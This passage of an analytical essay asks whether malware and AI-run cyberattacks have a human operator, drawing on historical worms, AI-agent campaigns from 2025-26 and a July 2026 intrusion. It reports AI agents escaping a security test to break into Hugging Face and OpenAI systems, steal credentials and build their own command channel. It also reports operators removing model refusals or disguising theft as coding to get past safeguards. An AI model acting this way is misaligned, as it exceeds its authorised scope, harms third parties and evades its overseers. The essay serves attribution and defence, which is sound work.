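The trained analysts were also less likely to use base rates, meaning how common each explanation is in general. For the forty accounts, ignoring base rates would favour the ownerless explanation, since thieves are common and no ownerless population has been publicly confirmed. A team that remembered to list that explanation could therefore take it too seriously.

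If the team forgets to list it, ACH cannot correct the omission. An example with invented figures shows why. For simplicity, it leaves out the unknowing owner. The evidence is three weeks without any sign of an operator.

| Explanation | Probability beforehand | Chance of three quiet weeks if true | Afterwards, all four listed | Afterwards, only the first two listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal is directing it | 80% | 2% | 19% | 62% |
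| A state is directing it | 10% | 10% | 12% | 38% |
| Launched and left | 8% | 50% | 48% | not listed |
| Ownerless population | 2% | 90% | 21% | not listed |

The results are the products of the two starting figures in each row, scaled to add up to 100%. With all four explanations listed, the probability that anyone is directing the software falls from 90% to 31%. With only the first two, it stays at 100% whatever the evidence, because those two explanations have to share the whole total. The silence only shifts probability between them, raising the state's share from 11% to 38%, since a spy agency would probably hide better than a gang. ACH in its usual form, which has no numbers, has the same weakness, because the surviving hypothesis is only the least bad of those listed.

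Adding a column for "something else" is of limited help because it makes no definite predictions, so analysts cannot judge whether a piece of evidence fits it. People also underestimate how likely the unlisted possibilities are. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) gave people a list of reasons why a car might not start, with several major causes removed. The participants, including experienced mechanics, assigned far too little probability to "all other problems". Heuer recommended consulting colleagues with different perspectives when drawing up the list, but a team can use the grid to evaluate an ownerless population only if someone thinks of that possibility.

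### Reading purpose into software

People also make the opposite error and see purpose or independence in software that has little of either. More than a fifth of Jones and Bergen's judges mistook ELIZA, a simple rule-based program, for a human. Brotherton and French cite research in which people ascribed human-like intentions to flat shapes moving around a screen.

Researchers may also be prone to this. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared studies of scheming by AI systems with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers had read too much into striking anecdotes and had no clear theory of what would count as language. Summerfield and colleagues saw the same weaknesses in research on scheming, where a model that resists its overseers may simply be doing what its prompt encouraged. Their criticism has less force against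 accounts of the 2026 break-ins, because logs record what the agents did, but it still applies to claims about why they did it.

Being quick to see intention therefore does not by itself lead people to infer a human operator. Whether they attribute the intention to a person or to the software depends partly on what they think software can do, which they learn from experience. An investigator who has read a lot about rogue AI might look at the forty accounts and interpret the copying as a sign that the software wants to survive and the untouched wallet as its savings, although an ordinary worm whose author had lost interest could leave the same traces.

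## Malware that ran without anyone in control

Computer worms have been running without anyone in control since at least 1988. In known cases, malicious activity has had an operator without a command server, or a command server without an operator. A team therefore can't infer whether someone is operating the forty stolen accounts just from whether there is a command server.

### Worms with no way to receive orders

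On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that broke into Unix machines through flaws in their utility programs and copied itself onto them. Spafford's *The Internet Worm Incident* reports that it spread to thousands of computers and disrupted the internet for days. Morris had meant it to spread slowly and unnoticed. The worm checked whether a machine already had a copy, but Morris expected administrators to fake a "yes", so he made it install another copy about one time in seven anyway, which was often enough to overload the machines. He and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for stopping the worm, but the network was so clogged that they arrived too late.

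Morris wrote and launched the worm but could not control or recall it. He gained nothing from it and was convicted of a crime. Investigators found the right man by relying on the weak presumption, but the strong presumption was false within hours of the release.

Slammer, which appeared on 25 January 2003, was much simpler, at only 376 bytes. It picked internet addresses at random and sent each one a single packet, which was enough to infect any unpatched copy of Microsoft's database software. It did nothing but spread, and it had no command channel through which its author could call it off. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, estimated that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. After about three minutes the worm was probing more than 55 million addresses a second, and within ten it had reached over 90%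 of the vulnerable machines, at least 75,000 in all. The traffic alone knocked out cash machines and led to cancelled flights. Many sites blocked Slammer's packets within an hour, but by then almost every vulnerable machine had been infected.

Nobody has identified the author of the Slammer worm. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that no one claimed the worm, that its code contained no comments or signatures, and that researchers never found the first infected machine. Much of the code came from a published demonstration by the researcher David Litchfield. He later noticed that half of the program set values in the processor one way and half another. In *The Inside Story of SQL Slammer*, he suggested that at least two people wrote it, though he called this just a theory. Slammer was still circulating when he wrote in 2010.

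No trace identifies Slammer's author, so the belief that a person wrote it rests on general knowledge. That was enough in 2003, when only a person could have written it.

### Conficker's unanswered calls

Conficker had a command system, and for several months someone was clearly using it. The worm appeared in November 2008 and spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched a few weeks earlier. Each day, all the infected machines generated the same new list of 250 random-looking domain names and tried to contact them. The worm's author could send out new instructions by registering any one of these names, so defenders had to block all 250.

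The Conficker Working Group, a coalition of companies and researchers, registered or blocked the domain names in advance and directed many of them to sinkholes, which are servers that record every machine that connects but give it no orders. Sinkholing cuts a botnet off from its controller and also gives a rough count of the infected machines.

According to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, the worm's author repeatedly released new versions that countered what defenders had just done. When researchers cut off a file that the first version downloaded from an outside website, the next version carried its own copy. After the working group began blocking domains, a later version raised the daily list of domains to 50,000 and let infected machines pass updates directly to one another. The working group made small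 errors on two occasions in March 2009, and the attackers used them to update part of the botnet. In April they installed a program that sold fake antivirus software and removed itself on 3 May. The Rendon Group thought the worm's author had probably rented the botnet to a criminal gang.

In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) studied sinkhole records of the Conficker worm from February 2009 to September 2014. Nearly a million machines were still infected and trying to reach their controllers, years after the attackers had largely abandoned the worm. People seemed to be replacing Windows XP computers faster than they were removing Conficker. An investigator who examined one of these machines in 2014 would have seen it contact a command address every day and, because of the sinkholes, often seen a server accept the connection. Nothing in that traffic would have indicated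 that the botnet had no operator.

Conficker's purpose was unclear. Some analysts believed a state had built it as a weapon, while others thought it was a decoy for more profitable malware or a test of the world's defences. Another theory was that the author planned to sell the computing time. The Rendon Group found little public evidence that a state was involved, and its report did not identify the author. In 2011, police in several countries arrested people connected with the fake antivirus business, but they could have rented the botnet without having created it.

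### A command server for seven dollars

PlugX is a remote-access tool that hacking groups linked to Chinese intelligence have used for more than 15 years. One of these groups, which security firms call Mustang Panda, is associated with a version that spreads by itself on USB drives. When someone plugs an infected drive into a computer and opens what looks like its contents, the malware installs itself. It then infects other drives and contacts a fixed address for commands. It also copies certain files to a hidden folder on the drive, so that the drive can carry them off a computer that has no internet connection.

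By September 2023, one of the worm's four known command addresses had stopped responding. Researchers at the French security company Sekoia obtained it from a hosting provider for $7. They set up a simple web server and were soon getting about 1,000 requests a second (Aimé and Meslay, 2024, *Unplugging PlugX*). Sekoia had expected a few thousand victims, according to The Record. Between 90,000 and 100,000 internet addresses contacted the server every day, and over six months the total passed 2.5 million, from more than 170 countries.

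The daily figure is the better guide to the worm's size. Many providers change their customers' addresses regularly, so a six-month total can count one computer many times. Asghari and colleagues warn that such counts can be ten times too high within days. They can also be too low, because a whole office may share one address.

Any of these computers would have carried out commands from Sekoia. Conficker's author had used encryption to stop anyone who registered a domain from hijacking the botnet, but PlugX had no such protection. The malware contained half of the key to its messages, and whoever ran the server supplied the other half. SecurityWeek's *Self-Spreading PlugX USB Drive Malware Plagues Over 90k IP Addresses* quotes Sekoia's warning that anyone who took over the server could repurpose the infected machines. If an operator is someone who directs a system or could stop it, Sekoia,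 a French security company, was now the worm's operator. An investigator who traced the traffic from a victim's computer that autumn would have found a working command server, paid for and run by people who had nothing to do with the attack.

Aimé and Meslay found it hard to say whether the map of infections reflected a purpose. Many infections were in countries where China had invested in ports and railways, which would make sense for a spying operation, but China invests everywhere and the worm had been spreading for years. By then the map might show little more than where people had carried their USB drives. They also left open what had happened to the other three command addresses. One appeared to be running INetSim, a program that malware researchers use to imitate internet services, so it may have been another researcher's trap.

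Removing the worm from a computer was technically easy. PlugX has a built-in command to delete itself, and a single reply from the server, identical for every machine, was enough to trigger it. But this left the USB drives infected. Sekoia also worked out a sequence of six replies that would clean the drives, but only those plugged in at the time. Sekoia considered this method very intrusive because it moved the owner's files and deleted others.

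Sekoia left the decision to national authorities and built a website where each country could see its own infections and choose which networks to clean. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for the records and 22 were interested in active cleaning. Ten went ahead, under the supervision of the Paris prosecutor and a French police cyber unit. The campaign sent 59,475 cleaning messages to 5,539 addresses, a small fraction of those that connected every day. In the United States, the FBI obtained court warrants and deleted PlugX from thousands of computers, an operation covered in Schneier's *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* (2025).

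The French authorities said the botnet had been used for espionage, according to Security Affairs. That plausibly explains why someone built it, but no spy was receiving anything through it while the address was dead.

### Orders without a server

Mozi, a botnet of routers, video recorders and similar devices that appeared in 2019, had people in control but needed no central command server. The infected devices passed configuration files to one another over a network based on BitTorrent and checked each file for a digital signature that only Mozi's creators could produce. The lack of a server therefore didn't mean that nobody was in charge. PlugX's hidden folders on USB drives pose a similar problem, because a drive carried by hand doesn't appear in network traffic.

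In 2021, 360 Netlab's *The Mostly Dead Mozi and Its' Lingering Bots* reported that police had taken Mozi's creators into custody. The researchers, who had assisted the police, expected the botnet to shrink slowly, but it was still infecting new devices every day. Mozi seemed to have no one controlling it. Then in August 2023 its activity collapsed. Researchers at the security firm ESET found a message instructing each device to replace Mozi with a version that lacked most of its functions. WeLiveSecurity's *Who killed Mozi?* explains that the sender had signed the message with the correct private keys, so ESET suspected either the creators or Chinese police who had made the creators cooperate. Someone could still shut down most of the botnet about two years after the arrests, a far longer period than the forty accounts' three weeks of silence.

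The shutdown of the Mozi botnet was incomplete. Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen monitored it for ten months in 2025 and report in *MoZombie* that they found about 12,500 infected hosts a day, but no new instructions or versions of the malware. Half of the infections they tracked lasted less than 11 hours, so Mozi survived by constantly infecting devices, perhaps often the same ones. At one Pakistani internet provider, the number of infected addresses rose from 4 to 1,014, which the researchers attribute to old, vulnerable devices coming online. An investigator could easily have mistaken that increase for a new campaign.

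| Malware | How orders could reach it | Who could give orders after its makers left |
|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | No route | Nobody |
| Slammer | No route | Nobody |
| Conficker | Daily domain names, later also other infected machines | The author, or possibly a very skilled hijacker |
| PlugX worm | Fixed server addresses | Anyone who took over an address |
| Mozi | Signed files passed between devices | Whoever held the private keys |

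A command channel is evidence that somebody once planned to give orders. A reaction to recent events, such as Conficker's new versions in early 2009, is better evidence of a current operator. The Rendon Group describes another example from 2008, when the security firm FireEye was registering the domains of Srizbi, a large spam botnet, to keep its controllers out. After about two weeks FireEye could no longer afford this, and the controllers took the botnet back. Nobody had kept the PlugX address, even though it cost only $7, which suggests its owners had lost interest. But Mozi shows that someone who has been silent for years may still have the keys.

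### Looking for the wrong person

In other well-known cases, there was an operator, but investigators suspected the wrong one. In February 1998, intruders broke into unclassified US military computers while Washington was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq. Some of the traffic passed through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, and officials feared that Iraq was behind it. The investigation, known as Solar Sunrise, led to two teenagers in California and an 18-year-old Israeli who had coached them. The timing and route had seemed to fit Iraq, but anyone could have attacked that month and sent the traffic through the Gulf.

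The malware Olympic Destroyer disabled computers at the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang during the opening ceremony in February 2018, and the attackers deliberately misled investigators. Analysts found resemblances to the tools of North Korean and Chinese groups. One of the strongest clues was a hidden record of the software used to build the program, which matched the record in malware from Lazarus, a North Korean group. Kaspersky then showed that this record didn't fit the rest of the code, so somebody must have copied it in. In 2020, American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

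The press also reported a false culprit for Slammer. Weeks after the outbreak, the magazine Computerworld published a story in which a member of a Pakistan-based militant group claimed responsibility. The supposed militant was Brian McWilliams, a freelance journalist in New Hampshire who wanted to teach reporters to be more sceptical, according to CBS News' *Journalist Perpetrates Internet Hoax*. Computerworld withdrew the story after three hours.

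These errors show how easily timing, style or a false confession can produce a suspect. They don't by themselves count against the presumption of a human operator, since people carried out the first two attacks and nobody doubts that a person wrote Slammer. Investigators corrected the Iraq theory because they found the teenagers responsible. If nobody had been behind the intrusions, they would have had no better suspect to replace Iraq.

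### What human authorship can establish

As far as anyone knows, people wrote every worm and botnet before AI agents. This base rate is very strong evidence that a human caused the activity, but much weaker evidence that a human is still directing it, because people often lose control of self-spreading software. The Record's *Mozi botnet authors arrested in China* reports that most botnets of internet-connected devices now have parts that can keep spreading after police arrest the authors or seize the servers. It gives Hoaxcalls, which defenders tried to take down in April 2020, as another example.

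It is unclear how often malware loses its operator. The worms described here are famous partly because they were unusual, so they can't be used to estimate the share of all malware that does. The share would also differ greatly depending on whether machines or incidents were counted, since one abandoned worm can account for hundreds of thousands of infections. A new intrusion into a particular company is still far more likely to have a living operator than these cases might suggest.

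The old worms are also a poor guide to how long a population of adaptive malware could last, because they all depended on fixed methods and a supply of neglected machines. Litchfield notes that patching completely prevented reinfection by Slammer. Mozi was still using flaws that had been public for years, and infected routers had no way to find new ones.

Two modules of the Mozi botnet mined cryptocurrency into a wallet its developers had chosen, but the software could not spend it on servers. Worms that could neither find new flaws nor pay for their own hosting still lasted for years. AI agents that could do both would not have to depend on routers that people had forgotten to update.

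## AI-run attacks in which investigators found an operator

AI agents can change their plans when an attack fails, so they need less help from the people who start them than the old worms did. Investigators have still traced several agent-run attacks from 2025 and 2026 to people. These cases are the best evidence for the presumption of a human operator, but some are much stronger than others. Investigators found the operator's aliases and home city in one case and some comments in Russian in another.

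### Operators on the model provider's own service

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal it labelled GTG-2002 had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to extort money from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal gave the agent a file of standing instructions. The agent looked for ways into the victims' networks, collected passwords, helped choose which data to steal and analysed the victims' finances to set the ransom demands, which sometimes exceeded $500,000. Anthropic did not publicly name the criminal or give a figure for the model's share of the work.

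Three months later, Anthropic reported on GTG-1002, a spying campaign that targeted about 30 organisations and breached a few of them. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decision points per campaign, for example to approve the move from scouting to attack or to decide which data to take. They also had to check the results, because Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group with high confidence, but it published little of its evidence.

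A model can do 90% of the work in an attack and still have very little control over it. In GTG-1002, people directed the attack by choosing the targets and approving the important steps. But a victim would have had trouble detecting those few decisions among thousands of automated requests.

Anthropic could see more of the attacks than the victims could because the attackers' instructions passed through its computers. An operator can avoid this exposure by running an open-weight model or using someone else's access to a commercial one. Operators in later cases did both.

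### The Hermes campaign

In July 2026, Unit 42 described a hacker who used Hermes Agent, an open-source harness, with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The hacker sent the agent tasks through Telegram. Unit 42 recovered a single instruction from one session in May and a long record of what the agent did next.

The agent found 84 installations of one product on the internet, failed to break into any and decided the product wasn't worth more effort. It then compared ten families of software and switched to a more widely used product. A search turned up 25,209 Chinese systems running it. The agent sampled about 100 of them, probed about 40 and found three with a vulnerable version, but couldn't get into those either.

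*An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026), a summary by UT Austin's security centre, RSOC, says the operator sent one instruction and "walked away". Unit 42's own wording is more cautious. It could not recover any further instructions, but the operator may have sent some.

The operator carried out the successful attacks manually, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 servers belonging to others. The operator attacked one target, a government body in Malaysia, over several days, adjusting the method and later hiding behind a proxy. Unit 42 saw more intent in this attack than in the agent's indiscriminate scanning.

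The agent exposed its operator when, in response to a Telegram command, it started a file server in the operator's home directory. Anyone on the internet could then read the access keys, target lists, command history and session logs. Unit 42 linked the activity to the aliases knaithe and KnYuan and to a GitHub account with a tool that collects news of software flaws. It concluded that the operator was a self-described security researcher in the Chinese city of Zhuhai. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* reports moderate confidence in that location.

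Without the exposed directory, the owners of the scanned Chinese systems would have had little evidence of who was responsible. An analyst who inferred a motive from the victims might even have looked for someone outside China.

The security company CloudSEK found a similar arrangement that summer in a campaign aimed mainly at cryptocurrency organisations. An operator gave a fleet of agents their tasks over Telegram, and the agents carried out the intrusions unattended. Stolen wallet keys and mining revenue went back to the operator. CloudSEK discovered this because anyone could browse the operator's home folder. In late July the operator was working on a command channel that used a blockchain, which would have left investigators without a single server to seize.

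### Cases from autumn 2026

Google's analysts believe a system they named exploit_agent carried out the first cyberattack with no human involved at any stage of the intrusion, as Otto reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026). The system compared the code of popular web software before and after each security fix, identified the flaw the fix had repaired, and wrote and ran an attack on that flaw. Two months earlier, Google had seen nothing like this used against real targets, according to Riley's *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (2026).

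The analysts found exploit_agent on an exposed server, together with data from its victims, many of them apparently French media, entertainment and education websites. They attributed it to Russian speakers because of Russian comments in the code, but named no group or state. One comment was an instruction to enter the access keys "right here, not in the chat" when setting up the system. One hacker could have written that for another, but it also sounds like a coding assistant talking to its user, in which case the comment is in Russian because the user was writing in Russian.

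Either way, somebody had to enter the keys. The comment is therefore good evidence that a person launched exploit_agent, but it doesn't show that anyone was watching when the attacks ran. The published evidence fits "launched and left" at least as well as "directed", though whoever controlled the server could presumably have shut the agent down.

The security company Acronis found a clearer operator in November 2026. According to Acronis' *BOSSAI*, one person in Taiwan built a network of 12 AI agents and used it against hundreds of organisations in 11 countries, including emergency services and universities. The agents divided up the work of maintaining the system, looking for weaknesses and attacking, and the operator had told them not to bother their owner with questions. Acronis could see all of the infrastructure, so it had far more evidence than any victim had.

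Commercial models helped the operator build the system but refused to carry out attacks, so the operator switched to locally run models altered to remove their refusals. These models were less capable, made many mistakes, and sometimes produced more information than the operator could handle.

The agents also skipped a Honduran military base because they judged it out of scope, although Acronis thought it a potentially lucrative target. An analyst who tried to infer the operator's interests from the list of victims would have been studying how the agents interpreted their instructions. Even though Acronis could see the whole system, it was unsure of the motive. It presumed the operator wanted money but also called the campaigns espionage.

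The Symantec Threat Hunter Team had less evidence about the agent that searched for exposed language models to hijack. This case is the nearest real counterpart to the forty stolen accounts. The team caught the agent with a honeypot, a decoy that posed as an unprotected AI service. An agent has to send its instructions to the model it hijacks, so the decoy received all of them.

The instructions allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval, according to Poireault's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026). They covered about 74 tools, including ones for stealing passwords and managing botnets, and presented the theft as ordinary software development so that commercial models would cooperate. A separate request contained a script for mining Monero, a hard-to-trace cryptocurrency.

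Symantec's researchers refer to the "operators" of this agent, but Poireault doesn't report that they identified any. The instructions are strong evidence that someone prepared the agent for crime. Because an abandoned copy would have sent the same text, they can't show whether that person was still steering the agent, or could still have stopped it, when it contacted the decoy.

The best evidence of people steering agents during an attack comes from a Unit 42 survey. In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (2026), Dekel and Fakterman examined campaigns that combined human attackers with autonomous agents. Faisal's *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (2026) reports more than ten such campaigns between July and September 2026. In each, attackers first planted a web shell, a small program that lets an intruder run commands through a website. They then handed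 over to an agent, which explored the network, collected passwords and moved to other machines. People still set the objectives, for example by telling the agent to target the payment system.

The handover was visible in the timing, as the median gap between commands fell from 23.9 seconds while a person was in control to 1.4 seconds once the agent took over. In one attack, an agent ran about 800 different commands in 140 minutes of activity. The Jerusalem Post's *AI cyberattacks are 1600% faster than humans, Palo Alto Networks reveals* equates this with a command every 1.4 seconds, but the average is one every 10.5 seconds. That average doesn't show how fast the agent was in its bursts, so an investigator would need the individual gaps to notice it.

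The Jerusalem Post also reports that people still drove most of the attacks and that attackers edited their prompts during them. This supports the strong presumption better than anything known about exploit_agent or the Symantec agent. But the survey covered attacks in which someone broke in and then handed over to an agent, so it can't show how often agents work without such a person.

### Which traces a careful operator could remove

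| Trace | Example | Would it survive a more careful operator? |
|---|---|---|
| Tasking channel | Telegram messages in the Hermes and CloudSEK cases | Partly. Steering requires some channel, but one long prompt at the start can replace it. |
| Language | Russian comments in exploit_agent | No. A model can write comments in any language. |
| Target list | The repeated attacks on a Malaysian government body | Partly. Persistence can suggest a person's interest, but agents also choose targets and retry. |
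| Payment | GTG-2002's ransom demands | Often, if the operator wants money. A spy may never collect any. |
| Operator's mistake | Open home folders in the Hermes and CloudSEK cases | No. Better settings would have kept the folders private. |
| Model provider's records | Claude accounts used by GTG-2002 and GTG-1002 | No, if the operator runs an open-weight model or hijacks someone else's access. |

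Payment is the hardest trace for an operator to remove, because a thief has to collect the money to gain anything. In an intrusion described in eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours*, the attacker told the victim during ransom negotiations which kinds of AI tools had done the work. Unit 42, which investigated, concluded that a person had set the objectives and made the consequential decisions while agents did the rest.

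A language model could also conduct such a negotiation, so the conversation alone doesn't prove that a person was present. Money that reaches someone's bank account is better evidence, though it shows only that someone benefited. Cryptocurrency mining is weaker evidence than a ransom because it can continue after the wallet's owner has stopped monitoring it.

Tasking messages are better evidence of steering, but investigators saw them in the Hermes and CloudSEK cases only because they could read the operators' files. To the victim, an agent that has just received an order may look the same as one that chose its next step alone.

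AI agents also make adaptation weaker evidence of a human operator. Adaptation pointed to a person in Conficker's case because its new versions had to come from one. The Hermes agent, however, changed its method and target after a failure, and investigators recovered no instruction telling it to do so. A quick response to a blocked attack is now only weak evidence of a person, although a response to something the agent couldn't see, such as a news report, would still be useful evidence.

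The agents in Dekel and Fakterman's survey wrote section headers into their commands and, in more than half the campaigns, left notes explaining their reasoning. These traces help investigators recognise an agent, but they don't help much in finding its operator. Faisal explains that agents write new code for each victim, so no stable fingerprint ties an attack to a particular group.

### How these cases came to light

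Researchers learned of many of these operators, including those in the Hermes, CloudSEK and exploit_agent cases, because someone had left a server open. Google found another agent system, which it called Recon, on an exposed command server, according to CyberInsider. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (2026) reports that the security company Hunt.io found open directories belonging to an operation against the ministry. An agent was exploring the ministry's network on its own at the time.

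This group excludes operators who secure their servers. It also excludes most cases in which investigators found nobody, since a security company has less reason to publish a report when it has not identified a culprit. The published record therefore overstates how often investigators can find an operator.

An example with invented figures shows how large the effect could be. Suppose investigators find an operator in 20% of AI-run attacks, and publish half of those cases but only 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 attacks, they would publish 100 with an operator and 40 without. Operators would then appear in 71% of published cases, more than three times the rate at which investigators found them.

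This bias affects the estimate of how often investigators find operators, but it isn't evidence that the untraced attacks had no operator. Given the long history of human attackers, competent criminals are the most likely explanation for most of the untraced 80%.

Searching for open servers also helps test the presumption, because it could find an agent with no owner. Such an agent could publish its own working folder by mistake, just as the Hermes agent published its operator's, and the logs might contain no messages from a person for months. The researchers attributed all five of the operations they found this way to human attackers, which counts somewhat in favour of the presumption.

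Five cases are too few to show that ownerless operations are rare. Even if they were a random sample of agent operations with open servers, finding no ownerless ones among them would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true share as high as 45%. The true share is probably far lower, but the reasons to think so come from the history of cybercrime and the limits of current agents, not from these cases. The cases may also not be independent. Tenable groups seven reported incidents under three actors, so counting incidents can make the evidence look broader than it is.

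Analysts can also leave out, from the start, the possibility that an attack had no human operator. When Tenable assessed a campaign against Taiwan that became public in August 2026, it considered three possibilities: a state-sponsored group, a contractor close to the state, or someone trying to frame China. It favoured a contractor or a patriotic hacker, with state sponsorship a close second. All three possibilities involve people, so even a sound choice among them is not evidence that people were responsible.

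### An attack with no named operator

In September 2026, an autonomous AI agent scanned a Spanish firm for weaknesses and then accessed files and data. Fadilpašić reported the attack on 17 September in *Autonomous AI agent hit Spanish firm with vulnerability scans* (2026), when the investigation was still under way and no operator had been named. Because the attack was reported before investigators knew whether they would find anyone, it is a useful check on a record made up mostly of solved cases.

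Based on the other cases, the most likely explanation was a criminal. The agent's autonomy weakened that explanation only slightly, because the operators of BOSSAI and the Hermes agent had also left their agents to work alone. But the Hugging Face intrusion two months earlier had come from a company's own security test, so it would also have made sense to ask AI developers to search their records for the Spanish firm's addresses.

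If investigators fail to find an operator, the agent may still have had one who kept the server closed and used a local model. But the investigators may never publish a final report on such a case, which would leave it out of counts of how often AI-run attacks lead back to a person.

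## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion as two companies investigated it

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found an intruder on its production servers and did not know who it was. A week later it learned that the intruder was a large group of OpenAI's agents, which had broken out of a security test. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and for several days nobody at OpenAI knew that they had. Both companies and a team of outside researchers have since published detailed accounts, so readers can compare what each company believed on a given day with what was happening.

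### Two guesses about the model

Hugging Face published its first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July, three days after the last attacker action it later recovered. It said that a malicious dataset had exploited flaws in the software that processes uploaded data, and that the intruder had then collected access keys and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company had a log of more than 17,000 actions from many short-lived sandboxes, or disposable computing environments. It concluded that an autonomous agent system had driven the attack "end to end".

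This was correct. In a fuller timeline later that month, Hugging Face wrote that "No human directed the individual steps". The line is among the excerpts skybrian posted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

Hugging Face also reported the incident to law enforcement, as companies often do after a break-in by an unknown party. It named no suspect and did not know which model the agents were using. It said the attacker might have jailbroken a hosted model, meaning tricked a commercial service into ignoring its safety rules, or might have run an open-weight model with no restrictions. Hugging Face had reason to consider both, because its own staff had tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the requests, and had to switch to an open-weight model.

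Both guesses were wrong. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public, and on a research prototype it never meant to release. OpenAI had deliberately reduced their safeguards to measure the most they could do in an attack, and nobody had jailbroken them.

The two guesses cover most ways an outsider could get a capable model without restrictions. They leave out the developer, which doesn't need to trick its own model or download someone else's. More evidence about the attack could have favored one guess over the other, but it could not have led to OpenAI unless someone added a third possibility.

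Hugging Face had little reason to add one on 16 July. Until then, the AI-run attacks that investigators had publicly explained had led back to people, and Anthropic and Meta admitted only in the weeks after this attack that their own models had hacked real systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

One clue was that the agents seemed to Hugging Face to be using a harness built for security research, which was close to the truth. But criminals can use such tools too, and the man behind the Hermes campaign called himself a security researcher.

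The stolen data was a better clue. According to the part of the timeline quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets whose names suggested a link to ExploitGym or CyberGym, two tests of hacking skill. Few criminals would have a use for these datasets, but the agents also took database passwords, tokens for the company's messaging service and four private code repositories, which would be useful to a thief or a spy. An analyst going by the stolen data could therefore have found support for almost any theory about the intruder.

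### How OpenAI traced the attack to itself

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about the breach on 17 July, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. It was asking, as a customer, whether the intruder had reached any of its data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, puts the contact a day earlier, based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. On either date, OpenAI's agents were still active and uncontained in its own research network.

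At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving Artifactory, a program that stores software packages. OpenAI ran its own copy so that agents without internet access could install packages. Staff traced the activity to agents taking the ExploitGym test and began stopping the test that afternoon, but they saw no connection to Hugging Face.

The agents had gone on to break into OpenAI's own systems, and the tool's alert came from that activity, which had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. While investigating it, staff found that agents had been storing files in an account at another company, which the report calls Organization 1. The account belonged to one of that company's customers, whose login details had leaked onto the internet. The files included credentials for Hugging Face.

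On 20 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again so that it could cancel them. The two companies then compared what they had found.

| What matched | How else it could have come about |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found. | Hugging Face was also replacing credentials as a precaution. |
| The network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server appeared in Hugging Face's evidence. | An outside hacker could have taken over the server and attacked through it. |
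| The same Organization 1 account appeared in both investigations. | The login details were public, so unrelated intruders could have used them. |

Each match has another possible explanation, but two unrelated incidents would be very unlikely to share all three, so the companies could be nearly certain that they were investigating the same attack. The matches did not yet show who had carried it out. A person who had hacked OpenAI and then used its server against Hugging Face would have left the same three matches. An investigator who presumes a human operator would have found this the obvious explanation, because a company whose server is used in an attack is often another victim.

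Hugging Face's logs may have contained traces of OpenAI since 10 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's defences turned some of the agents away as bots that day because they were connecting from an OpenAI server. But connections from OpenAI's servers were not unusual, because OpenAI was a customer.

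OpenAI had the evidence that ruled out an outside hacker. Its transcripts of the test contained the agents' commands and the reasoning they wrote before each one. Wijk and colleagues later took a random sample of 100 messages that the agents had sent one another and looked for the action that produced each. They estimated that the agents in their set of transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Hugging Face had recovered some of the agents' logs from a machine outside its network, but it had no comparable evidence.

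Solving the case therefore depended on an alert about a different break-in and on a company willing to report itself. Schneier expects that the same intrusion by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. The network name and the shared account would have been just as easy to match. But if the company had stayed silent, nobody outside it would have seen the transcripts, and an attack from a Chinese server on an important American technology company would have looked like espionage.

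On 20 July, Axios's *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the breach as one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. OpenAI disclosed its role the next day.

### Commands from other agents

Hugging Face correctly reported on 16 July that the attack had a command-and-control system, which moved from one public service to another. The agents had built this system.

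Like human hackers, the agents needed a way to send commands to servers they couldn't reach directly. Their base was an application they had taken over on Modal, a cloud computing service, and it had no direct connection to Hugging Face's internal servers. On 11 July, a few hours after an agent first ran its own commands on one of those servers, an agent wrote a small control program and installed it there. Every five seconds the program fetched a file of commands from a public dataset on Hugging Face's own website. It ran any new commands and uploaded the results to the same dataset. When it started on a new server, it also sent back temporary access keys and a description of the machine.

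The agents stored tools and stolen data in public repositories, which the security company HiddenLayer used in its own analysis.

An analyst who found the control program could correctly have called the dataset a command channel, but would have been wrong to infer a human commander, because the agents were writing the commands. With older botnets, a command channel showed that somebody had once planned to give orders. A channel is no longer proof of such a plan if the software can build one when it needs it.

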